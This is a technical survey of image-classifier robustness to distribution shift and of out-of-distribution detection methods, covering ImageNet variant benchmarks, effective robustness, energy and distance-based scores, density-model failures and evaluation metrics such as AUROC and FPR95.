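ImageNet-V2 is the mildest of these test sets. It consists of new photographs collected by repeating the procedure that produced the original ImageNet test set. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) reports that networks do noticeably worse on ImageNet-V2 than on the original, while people do about equally well on both. The drop in accuracy therefore can't be explained by the new photographs being harder for people.

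*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes ImageNet-R as 30,000 renditions, rather than photographs, of objects from 200 ImageNet categories, including paintings, embroidery and sketches. A sketch of a dog lacks the fur texture and colour of a photograph, so a network that relies on those cues will have trouble recognising it. ObjectNet shows everyday objects in unusual poses and against unusual backgrounds, and 113 of its categories overlap with ImageNet's.

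ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong, selected from a large number of downloaded, labelled pictures. It has 7,500 images in 200 categories, according to *Subspace Alignment for Vision-Language Model Test-time Adaptation* (2026).

Taori and colleagues found that networks less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet score close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above that level, each extra percentage point on ImageNet comes with a gain of at least eight points on ImageNet-A. This pattern results from how the images were selected, so the test partly measures how much a network differs from ResNet-50, and rapid progress on it does not imply equally rapid progress on unusual photographs in general.

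### Effective robustness

Better classifiers usually do better on unusual images too, which makes it hard to tell whether a method has improved robustness or just accuracy. Taori and colleagues separated the two by comparing 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. They first fitted a curve β to models trained without any special robustness method. For a model that scores x on the ordinary test set, β(x) is the score one would expect on the shifted set. The effective robustness of a model f is its score above that expectation:

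ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is accuracy on the ordinary set and acc₂ accuracy on the shifted one. Suppose ordinary models that score 80% on ImageNet typically score 68% on the shifted set, and those that score 85% typically score 74%. A model with scores of 80% and 71% then has an effective robustness of three percentage points. A model with scores of 85% and 74% has none, although it labels more of the shifted images correctly.

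A user would prefer the second model, so the paper also defines relative robustness, τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f), the change in shifted accuracy when a method turns model f into f′. Models trained to resist deliberate attacks show why both measures are needed. On a test that takes the worst frame from a short stretch of video, their effective robustness averaged +6.7 points, but the relative robustness of the ResNet-50 versions averaged −8.5 points. The training had lowered accuracy so much that the original models still did better on these frames.

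Robustness to artificial corruptions was a poor predictor of robustness to new photographs. Among models that used robustness methods or extra data, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. Most robustness methods gave no consistent benefit on the natural shifts. Training on much more data helped in several cases, but only by about one or two percentage points on ImageNet-V2, and one network trained on 300 million images gained nothing.

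The results on ImageNet-R were more encouraging. A model combining AugMix with a related method, DeepAugment, reached an effective robustness of 11.2 points, and the best model trained on extra data reached 29.1. Varied training pictures may help more when the new images differ in texture and style, as renditions do, than when they are just more photographs. The 0.24 applies only to ImageNet-V2, but the paper reports similar conclusions for its other sets of natural photographs and video frames.

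### The accuracy line

The curve β works because the relation between ordinary and shifted accuracy is often very regular. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) plots in-distribution (ID) accuracy against out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy for more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern networks. The OOD test sets cover new photographs, new camera locations and artificial corruptions, all with familiar labels.

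The points fall close to a straight line once both axes use the probit scale, which stretches the ends of the range near 0% and 100%:

Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD) = a·Φ⁻¹(acc_ID) + b.

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It maps 50% to 0, 84.1% to 1 and 97.7% to 2. If a = 1 and b = −0.5, a model with 84.1% ID accuracy has 69.1% OOD accuracy, and one with 97.7% has 93.3%. The drop shrinks from 15 points to about 4 even though both models are on the same line, so a smaller drop isn't in itself evidence of a more robust design.

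The line relating ordinary accuracy to out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy fit very closely for several shifts. R², the share of variation the line explains, was 0.996 for ImageNet-V2, 0.990 for artificial fog on CIFAR-10 and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. Changing a network's size, training time or number of training images moved it along the line but not off it. For shifts like these, an engineer can improve OOD accuracy just by improving ordinary accuracy, and can roughly predict the gain.

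The same study found shifts where the prediction fails. In one test, models had to detect tumours in images of breast tissue from a hospital absent from training. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. Hospitals stain and scan their tissue differently, and accuracy on the familiar hospitals doesn't show which models depend on those details. The prediction also failed on CIFAR-10 images with added Gaussian noise.

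Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) later showed, in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, that models with higher in-distribution (ID) accuracy sometimes have lower out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, and not only in theoretical worst cases. When this happens, researchers who pick the model with the best ordinary test score will miss the models that do best on the shifted images.

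One cause is a spurious correlation, a pattern that holds in the training photographs but has nothing to do with the label. If nearly all the training horses stand in fields and nearly all the cats sit indoors, a network can raise its ordinary score by learning to recognise grass. The more it relies on grass, the worse it will do on horses in stables. In *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023), the points under spurious correlation form a moon shape instead of a line. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that wrong labels in the training data and irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation between ordinary and OOD accuracy negative. They proved a lower bound on the OOD error of linear classifiers under these conditions.

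When the line does hold, engineers can use it to estimate a network's accuracy in a new setting without labelled images from that setting, which often cost much more than unlabelled ones. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) measures how often the two networks in a pair give the same answer, first on familiar images and then on new ones. Across many pairs, these agreement rates also form a line, with the same slope and intercept as the accuracy line. An engineer can therefore fit the line to the agreement rates and use it to convert a network's accuracy on familiar images into an estimate of its accuracy on the new ones.

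According to *ODP-Bench* (2025), current methods for predicting OOD accuracy fail when the test groups involve strong spurious correlations. The failure disappeared when the groups were based on category alone, which suggests that the correlations caused it. A warning would be most valuable in these cases, so a team that suspects its model relies on a spurious cue, like the grass in the horse photographs, still needs labelled images from the place where it will use the model.

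### Generated test images

Photographing objects in unusual settings is slow, and ObjectNet needed almost 6,000 workers. Image generators can produce such pictures with less labor. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) built *ImageNet-D* by giving Stable Diffusion prompts such as "a backpack in the wheat field". They combined 113 kinds of object with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials. They kept only the images that all four chosen models got wrong, and workers then checked that each image showed the named object. The final set has 4,835 images.

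ResNet-101's accuracy fell from 67.7% on ImageNet to 12.6% on ImageNet-D, and one version of CLIP, a model that learned from images with captions, fell from 68.0% to 21.9%. These scores are low mostly because ImageNet-D, like ImageNet-A, keeps images that models got wrong. Before that selection, a larger CLIP model was right on about 94% to 96% of the generated images, so the scores don't measure how often models fail on odd backgrounds. The failures do carry over to models that took no part in the selection.

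The chatbot-like models in the study lost less accuracy, dropping 16.8 points for MiniGPT-4 and 29.7 for LLaVA. But their task was easier, because each question offered only the right answer and one wrong one, so guessing would score 50%.

Unlike ImageNet-D, *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) varies the severity of each change to an image. It uses small add-ons to the image generator, one trained for each combination of object and change. Turning up an add-on's strength, s, gradually adds snow to the scene or makes it more like a cartoon. The benchmark covers six kinds of bad weather, such as fog and sandstorms, and eight visual styles. For each picture, it records a classifier's failure point, the lowest s at which the classifier gets the picture wrong.

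Failures under snow accumulated gradually, while most failures in the cartoon style came suddenly at a strength of about 1.5. The researchers suggest that networks may be labeling the cartoon images "comic book", an ImageNet category. If so, some of those errors are fairly sensible answers. The ranking of models could also change with strength. For paintings, a standard vision transformer did best of the designs compared at low strength but worst at high strength. An average over all strengths would not show this change to someone choosing a model only for mild conditions.

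The results also favour training a network first on images without labels. One network design had a relative corruption error of 0.926 after ordinary labelled training on ImageNet photographs. The error fell to 0.636 when the network first learned from the same photographs without labels, using a method called DINO. Labelled training on a larger collection gave 0.722.

Image generators can introduce errors into a test by distorting an object or changing more than the weather. Dünkel and colleagues filtered their generated images automatically, and a user study found that about 1% of the remaining images did not show the intended object. They also compared generated weather with real photographs for ten kinds of object. The classifier did worse on the real photographs, probably because those also differed in factors such as image quality and size. Real conditions rarely change one factor at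 a time, so a test that isolates snow is useful for diagnosis but may underestimate the total loss of accuracy in deployment.

*SEFAR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) uses image generation to look for failures of a stated requirement instead of producing a general score. One requirement is that a car must not accelerate when another vehicle is within ten metres ahead in the same lane. The system alters a detail that should not matter and checks whether the model's decision changes. Recolouring the vehicle ahead blue, green or teal consistently produced failures, as did replacing it with a truck. This gives engineers specific failures to fix, but does not estimate how often they would happen on the road.

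### Scores of recent models

By August 2025, the leading image models had closed much of the gap on the older tests. *DINOv3* (2025) compares several of them by keeping the pretrained network fixed and training only a simple classifier on top. The table gives accuracy in per cent, except for ImageNet-C, where it gives an error score (lower is better).

| Model | ImageNet | V2 | R | A | ObjectNet | C (error) |
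|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 81.4 | 91.1 | 86.9 | 79.0 | 19.6 |
| PEcore | 89.3 | 81.6 | 92.2 | 89.0 | 80.2 | 22.7 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 81.6 | 92.2 | 84.6 | 78.6 | 30.0 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 79.5 | 81.1 | 81.7 | 66.4 | 24.1 |

DINOv3 had the best result on ImageNet-C. In 2019, ResNet-50 had a mean corruption error (mCE) of 76.7 on it, or a raw error rate of about 61%. PEcore correctly classified 89.0% of ImageNet-A, a set made entirely of images that a ResNet-50 got wrong. ViT-22B, an older Google model, reached 94.3% on ImageNet-R under a slightly different procedure. Scores on ImageNet-R can exceed those on ImageNet because ImageNet-R has only 200 categories, so a higher score there doesn't mean drawings are easier to classify than photographs.

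Five years of larger models and training sets greatly improved results on drawings and corruptions but hardly changed the loss on ImageNet-V2, the mildest test, which uses a fresh batch of ordinary photographs. DINOv3 loses 7.0 points between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, and PEcore loses 7.7. In 2020, the best case that Taori and colleagues reported was a loss of 7.5 points.

*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) also argues that progress on ImageNet-C is harder to interpret than it used to be, because today's training sets, collected from the web, already contain blurred and compressed images. Ordinary edits still affect large models. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI and Meta with nine kinds of edit, including JPEG compression and changes in brightness. The edits shifted the models' internal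 descriptions of the images and lowered the accuracy of classifiers that relied on those descriptions.

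## How can a network notice that an image is unlike its training data?

A classifier whose only labels are dog, cat and horse cannot label a fox correctly, however accurate it is. A detector has to recognise such an image from signals inside the network, usually without any examples of unfamiliar images. Low softmax confidence is the most obvious signal, but networks often assign high confidence to images unlike anything in their training data.

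### Why networks are confident about unfamiliar images

Softmax compares only the known labels, so a fox can get a high confidence for "dog" just because it looks much less like a cat or a horse.

Training also rewards a network only for learning features that help separate the known classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a classifier for cars and trucks, which may confidently label a dog "truck" if the dog matches some of the features that separate trucks from cars. Shortcuts have the same effect. A network that recognises horses partly by the grass around them will also respond to a fox in a field.

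In one test, Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Its training had never required it to tell dogs from cats, and its internal features for the two overlapped heavily. A detector that used these features had an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random unfamiliar image as more unfamiliar than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5.

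A further cause is the ReLU, a unit in many networks that outputs max(0, t), leaving positive numbers unchanged and turning negative ones into zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for almost any input x there is a class k with

softmax(f(αx))ₖ → 1 as α → ∞,

where f gives the network's logits. In other words, if we keep scaling up an input, the network becomes almost certain of some label. The theorem needs only a mild condition, that no two classes have identical weights in the linear formulas described next.

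A ReLU network divides its input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region the logits are linear functions of the input. A straight path outwards eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on every logit changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the fastest-growing logit and the rest widens without limit. If the logits for "dog", "cat" and "horse" start equal, and "dog" grows by 0.3 per step while the other two grow by 0.1, the confidence in "dog" is 79% after 10 steps and 99.99% after 50.

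Pixel values have a maximum, so an image cannot be arbitrarily far from the training data, and the theorem does not directly apply to images. Hein and colleagues tested whether the effect still matters. They scaled up random noise until a network was 99.9% confident and then moved the pixel values back into the valid range. Across four networks, at least 98.7% of the resulting images still received confidence above 95%.

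Ordinary unfamiliar pictures produced a milder effect. A network trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 95% confidence on its own test images, 80% on photographs of house numbers and 76% on objects from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 other classes. These drops in confidence were too small for a threshold to separate the groups cleanly.

Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks, which compute their outputs from distances to the training examples, instead give nearly equal probabilities to all classes when an input is far from those examples.

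### Scores based on the logits

Many detectors need no retraining and compute a score from the logits zᵢ that the classifier already produces. In the three scores below, a higher value means a less familiar image:

- Maximum softmax probability: S(x) = 1 − maxᵢ softmax(z)ᵢ
- Maximum logit: S(x) = −maxᵢ zᵢ
- Energy: E(x) = −log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) proposed the energy score, E(x) = −T log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ/T), where T is a temperature. The simpler form sets T = 1.

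The table gives the scores for three invented images. The dog and fox images have the logits used earlier to show that softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

| Image | Logits (dog, cat, horse) | Softmax confidence | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dog | 5, 2, 1 | 93.6% | 5 | −5.07 |
| A fox | 0, −3, −4 | 93.6% | 0 | −0.07 |
| A dog beside a cat | 5, 5, 1 | 49.5% | 5 | −5.70 |

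Softmax confidence cannot separate the dog from the fox, but an energy threshold of −2.5 flags the fox and accepts the dog. The algebra shows what softmax loses:

log(maximum softmax probability) = E(x) + maxᵢ zᵢ.

Familiar images tend to have low energy and a high maximum logit. The log of the softmax confidence is the sum of the two, so much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images cancels out. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a familiar CIFAR-10 image and an unfamiliar image of a house number had softmax confidences of 1.00 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

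The last row of the table shows a problem that grows with the number of classes. Softmax confidence is low for the dog beside a cat because two labels fit, even though both animals are familiar. A classifier that distinguishes many similar dog breeds will often split its probability this way. Claros Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, cite this as a likely reason why the maximum logit beat softmax confidence by more than 10 points of AUROC in some large-scale tests but made little difference on CIFAR-10.

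Liu and colleagues compared the energy and softmax scores on a CIFAR-10 classifier, setting each threshold so that the detector accepted 95% of familiar images. On average over six unfamiliar datasets, the softmax score wrongly accepted 51% of the unfamiliar images and the energy score 33%. Average AUROC improved much less, from 90.9% to 91.9%, and energy had the lower AUROC on textures and house numbers.

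Liu and colleagues argue that energy is also a better score in theory, because it is aligned with the probability density of the images. In an energy-based model, density is proportional to exp(−E(x)), and ordinary training pushes down the energy of the correct label. But the usual training loss depends only on differences between logits. Adding 10 to every logit of one image would lower its energy by 10 without changing the loss, so training doesn't force energy to track density. Trained networks do usually give familiar images lower energy, but this is an empirical finding.

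Logit scores also tend to distinguish poorly between images for which a network is unsure which known label fits and images from outside the known classes. Li and colleagues compared ImageNet photographs to which several labels applied with photographs of objects outside ImageNet's categories. The logit scores separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6. In a broader test of 14 models, thresholds on these scores that accepted 95% of ImageNet photographs also accepted more than 60% of the unfamiliar images on average.

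### Distances between features

Just before it computes the logits, a network represents the image as a list of numbers h, called features. A detector can store the features of the training images and measure how far a new image's features are from them.

The Mahalanobis score uses the mean feature list μ_c of each class and a matrix Σ that records how features vary and move together within classes:

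S(x) = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c).

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to deviations in directions where familiar images vary a lot. Suppose two unrelated features have variances of 25 and 1. An image five units from the class mean along the first feature scores 5²/25 = 1, while an image five units away along the second scores 5²/1 = 25, even though both are the same ordinary distance from the mean.

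This score assumes that every class forms a cloud of the same shape. The nearest-neighbour score drops that assumption and takes the distance to the k-th nearest training image, as *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes:

S(x) = ‖h − h₍ₖ₎‖.

With k = 1, a single stray training image could make an unfamiliar picture look familiar, and a larger k reduces this risk. The drawback is that the detector must store training features and search them for each new image. Mahalanobis distance is also difficult to use with many classes, and Claros Olivares and Brockmeier report that it ran into numerical problems with 1,000 classes.

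Measuring distance works only if the features contain the information that separates the unfamiliar image from the familiar ones. To estimate how often they do, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real detector would not have the unfamiliar ones to train on. Even this classifier could not fully separate ImageNet from the harder unfamiliar sets, so some of the error seems to come from the features, and a better distance formula would not remove it.

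Much of the remaining error came from irrelevant features. Keeping only the feature directions that best separated a particular unfamiliar set raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 points on average. But directions chosen for one set made detection worse on others, so a designer cannot choose them without knowing what kind of unfamiliar images the network will receive. Detection improved slowly with model size. Even DINOv2, a large model trained on images from across the internet, had more than 5% error that Li and colleagues attributed to indistinguishable features.

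### Changing the activations first

ReAct and ASH edit the network's features, also called activations, before another method, such as energy, computes its score. ReAct caps every activation at a fixed limit, often set so that about 90% of activations on familiar images fall below it. The idea is that unfamiliar images tend to produce a few abnormally large activations, which can raise a logit by themselves.

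Suppose the logit for "dog" is the sum of three activations. An image of a dog produces activations of 1.5, 2.0 and 1.8, for a logit of 5.3. An image of a fox produces 0.2, 0.3 and 8.0, for a logit of 8.5, so the fox looks more familiar than the dog. Capping each activation at 2 leaves the dog's logit at 5.3 and lowers the fox's to 2.5.

ASH, short for activation shaping, removes the small activations instead. For each image, it keeps only the largest activations and sets the rest, often around 90%, to zero. One version leaves the remaining activations as they are, another sets them all to the same value, and a third scales them up. The method is based on the assumption that a few strong activations carry most of the useful information. With either method, the system can still take its label from the original activations and use the edited ones only for detection.

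Methods that edit a network's activations, such as ASH, depend on how that particular network's activations behave. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) compared nine scores in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. ASH came last when CIFAR-10 was the familiar data, but first on far-OOD images, which are very unlike the familiar data, when a 200-category subset of ImageNet was used instead.

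### Training with outliers

Designers can also collect unfamiliar images, called outliers, and train the network to be unsure about them. This method, outlier exposure, minimises

L = E_in[ CE(f(x), y) ] + α·E_out[ CE(f(x′), u) ].

CE is the cross-entropy, the usual penalty for a wrong prediction. The first term trains the network to label familiar images x correctly. The second trains it to predict u, which gives every class equal probability, for each outlier x′, and α sets the weight of this term. If the classes are three animals, the target for a picture of a car is a probability of one third for each animal.

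Liu and colleagues train on energy instead. They add the penalty

max(0, E(x_in) − m_in)² + max(0, m_out − E(x_out))²,

which keeps the energy of familiar images below m_in and that of outliers above m_out. With limits of −10 and −4, a familiar image with energy −8 adds a penalty of 4, and an outlier with energy −7 adds 9. Using a large collection of web images as outliers, they cut the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted for CIFAR-10 from 33% to 3.3%. Outlier exposure with softmax reached 8.5%.

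How much training on outliers helps depends heavily on which outliers the designers choose. If the training outliers show the same kinds of object as the test outliers, the task becomes ordinary classification with one more class. Zhang and colleagues found this flaw in the first version of OpenOOD, and version 1.5 requires that training and test outliers have no categories in common.

Hein and colleagues used noise as the outliers in training, so they did not have to guess what objects would appear. Their CIFAR-10 network's average confidence fell to 10% on noise, the lowest possible with ten classes, and from 80% to 33% on house numbers. But it stayed at 76% on CIFAR-100, the unfamiliar images most like its training data.

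The same limitation appears with real images. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with an extra "unfamiliar" class made of cups and skyscrapers. It recognized bottles and cans, which resemble cups, as unfamiliar, but not hamsters or mice, which are closer to porcupines.

Outlier exposure can also make a model less robust. In another experiment by Li and colleagues, it improved detection on most unfamiliar sets but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on covariate-shifted images. A network trained to give low confidence on a wide range of odd pictures may also give low confidence on familiar objects, such as a dog, when they appear in fog.

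Some methods do not use real outliers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that generate artificial outliers near the edges of the familiar data. These methods still rely on a guess about where real outliers will lie. The paper also describes LogitNorm, which limits overconfidence by holding the overall size of the logits constant during training.

### Why density models disappoint

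Another natural idea is to learn the probability density p(x) of the training images themselves and flag any image with a low density, or likelihood. A normalizing flow is a generative model that can compute this number. It maps each image x reversibly to a point z in a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian, and uses

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(∂z/∂x)|,

where the last term corrects for how much the mapping stretches or shrinks the space around the image.

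*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) showed that a flow model trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles gave photographs of house numbers a higher likelihood than new CIFAR-10 images. In bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood, CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.46 and house numbers 2.39. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image, which makes the density about 2³³⁰⁰ times higher for a typical house number.

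The same thing happened with two other kinds of generative model and with other pairs of datasets. For example, a model trained on images of clothing gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood than clothing. It did not happen in reverse: a flow trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood than house numbers. Averaging five models did not help.

Nalisnick and colleagues explain the result by saying that the house numbers "sit inside" CIFAR-10. The two sets have similar average pixel values, but the house numbers' values vary less, so they lie closer to the middle of the distribution, where density is high. Making images greyer, which reduces their variance, raised their likelihood.

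In high dimensions, samples usually fall away from the point of highest density. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) discusses this in terms of the typical set, the region that contains nearly all samples. A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions is densest at its centre, but nearly all its samples lie about 55 units away. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) therefore tests whether the likelihood of a small batch of images is unusually high or low. The test fails when familiar and unfamiliar images have similar likelihoods, as with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

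*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) instead attributes the failure to what the models learn. Flows mostly learn correlations between neighbouring pixels, and little about the objects shown. These correlations are much the same in all natural pictures, so a smooth image, such as one of a house number, is easy to predict pixel by pixel whatever it depicts.

These models never generate the house numbers to which they give such high likelihoods. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) explains this by noting that probability is density multiplied by volume. Simple images vary in fewer ways, so they can occupy a very thin region with high density but almost no probability. In a version of the paper's example, a model puts 99% of its probability in a flat sheet and 1% in a thin thread. If both are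 a thousand times thinner than they are long, the density at the centre of the thread is about ten times that of the sheet. The paper's detector accepts an image only if its likelihood is high and the surrounding region has enough dimensions.

A formula from 2022 by Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem connects several of these explanations. Let P be the familiar images, Q the unfamiliar ones and p_θ the model. The average advantage in log-likelihood of familiar images is

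E_P[log p_θ] − E_Q[log p_θ] = H(Q) − H(P) + KL(Q‖p_θ) − KL(P‖p_θ).

H is entropy, which is low for images that vary little. KL measures how badly the model fits each source. A model may fit the house numbers poorly, which helps detection, but their low entropy can outweigh this and make the total negative. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) shows that raising the entropy of the unfamiliar images improves detection, and confirms this on ten pairs of datasets.

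Researchers disagree about how much of the problem is due to bad estimation. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) cites work that rejects the typical-set explanation and attributes the problem to errors in the models. If familiar and unfamiliar images never overlap, a perfect model would give every unfamiliar image a density of zero, so in those cases the problem must involve some estimation error.

More accurate density estimates would still not guarantee that a network detects anomalies. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that density depends on the units and coordinates used to describe an image. Suppose the brightness b of a pixel is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A dark pixel with b = 0.1 and a bright one with b = 0.9 then have the same density. If we record b² instead, the dark pixel has nine times the density of the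 bright one, although the pictures haven't changed.

Li and colleagues argue that a detector needs the ratio p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x), which does not change with the coordinates. The ratio cannot be computed from p(x) alone. Järve and colleagues reply that density can still work in the right space. If unfamiliar images are spread uniformly in that space, the numerator is constant, and ranking images by low density gives the best possible AUROC.

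They tested the idea by fitting a density model to a network's features instead of to pixels. It performed about as well as leading detectors for CIFAR-10 but poorly on the 200-category subset of ImageNet, where its AUROC on near-OOD images was between 52% and 59%. A simple Gaussian reached 71%. They suspect that their model was too small for so many classes. Li and colleagues found that a Gaussian model of ImageNet features got better at detecting unfamiliar images as they made it fit the familiar features less well. It is probably better to measure density in features than in pixels, but a more accurate density model is not necessarily a better detector.

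### What no detector can guarantee

Every method above relies on an assumption about unfamiliar images, for example that they have low logits or lie far from the training features. In a theory first published in 2022, Fang and colleagues prove that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar images never overlap. For fully connected networks, it is learnable across all such cases only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are 256³⁰⁷² possible colour images of just 32 by 32 pixels, so the exception offers no practical guarantee.

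Suppose the training photographs of dogs include no dingoes. Dingoes might count as dogs and just happen not to appear, or they might be an unfamiliar species that the detector should flag. The training photographs are consistent with both possibilities, so whether the detector flags a dingo or accepts it, it will be wrong under one of them.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, asked which assumptions make detection possible. They first strengthened the negative result by disproving a conjecture from the 2022 paper. They showed that detection remains unlearnable if one assumes only that there is no overlap, even when the amount of training data is allowed to vary from case to case.

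If every unfamiliar image lies more than a distance τ from every familiar one, a detector can accept anything within τ of a training image and flag the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar image, and its false alarms become rarer as the training images cover more of the familiar region. If that region also has a known maximum size, designers can calculate in advance how many training images they need. Similar guarantees hold without this gap if the density of either the familiar or the unfamiliar images changes smoothly enough.

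Nearest-neighbour detectors closely resemble this rule, but nobody can measure τ for objects that have not yet appeared. The gap may also disappear in the features a network learns, as it largely did for dogs in the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks.

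## How is the detection of unfamiliar images measured, and how good is it?

A detector of unfamiliar images can wrongly flag a familiar image or wrongly accept an unfamiliar one. Raising the threshold score for flagging an image makes the first error rarer but the second more common. Researchers therefore either average a detector's performance over all thresholds or compare detectors at one agreed operating point.

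### Three measures from ten scores

Suppose a detector for the animal classifier scores five photographs of known animals and five of foxes.

| Images | Unfamiliarity scores |
|---|---|
| Dogs, cats and horses | 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 |
| Foxes | 5, 6, 7, 9, 10 |

AUROC is the probability that a random fox scores higher than a random known animal. There are 25 possible pairs. The known animal with a score of 8 outscores three foxes, and the fox scores higher in the other 22 pairs, so the AUROC is 22/25, or 88%. AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of foxes flagged against the share of known animals flagged as the threshold changes, and the area under it equals this probability.

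FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the detector gets 95% of the positives right. With five images of each kind, it has to get all five positives right to reach 95%. Papers disagree about which images are the positives. Zhang and colleagues count unfamiliar images as positive. To catch all five foxes, the threshold has to be 5, and the detector then also flags the known animal with a score of 8. That is one of the five known animals, so the false positive rate is 20%.

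*In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) instead treats familiar images as the positive class. To accept all five known animals, the detector has to accept every score up to 8, so it also accepts three of the five foxes. The false positive rate is then 60%, although the scores are the same. An FPR95 of 20% can therefore mean that a detector rejects a fifth of familiar images or that it accepts a fifth of unfamiliar ones. AUROC is the same whichever class is positive.

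AUPR, the area under the precision–recall curve, depends on precision, the share of flagged images that are really unfamiliar. Going down the list from the highest score, precision is 1/1, 2/2, 3/4, 4/5 and 5/6 at the five foxes. The average, 87.7%, is a common estimate of the AUPR. It would be 92.5% if the known animals were treated as the positives instead. AUPR also depends on the ratio of unfamiliar to known images. If there were ten copies of each known animal, the AUPR for foxes would fall to 57%, while the AUROC would stay at 88%. AUPR scores from test sets with different ratios are therefore not comparable.

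### OpenOOD v1.5

Zhang and colleagues reviewed the test settings of more than 100 papers and found no consistent choice of datasets. Some researchers had trained or tuned their detectors on the same unfamiliar images they used for testing, which inflates the scores. The OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark specifies which datasets to use. It is still in use in 2026, when *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* tests a new detector on all of the benchmark's four sets of familiar images.

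| Familiar data | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | Digits, house numbers, textures, scenes |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | Digits, house numbers, textures, scenes |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

ImageNet-1K is the usual version of ImageNet, with 1,000 categories, and ImageNet-200 is a subset of it. SSB-hard has 49,000 photographs from 980 other categories in the larger collection that ImageNet-1K comes from. NINCO is a much smaller, hand-checked set.

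Many detectors have settings to tune, such as the limit at which ReAct caps activations. OpenOOD v1.5 supplies separate unfamiliar images for tuning and requires that their categories differ from those in the test. The CIFAR sets use 1,000 pictures from 20 categories of Tiny ImageNet, and ImageNet uses 1,763 pictures from OpenImage-O. The rest of OpenImage-O is one of the far-OOD test sets, so tuning for ImageNet could still favour far-OOD images over near-OOD ones.

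The table shows AUROC in per cent for some of the roughly 40 methods tested by 2024. The CIFAR-10 classifier is a ResNet-18, and the ImageNet-1K classifier is a ResNet-50.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | ImageNet near | ImageNet far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
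| Nearest neighbour | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ReAct | 87.1 | 90.4 | 77.4 | 93.7 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

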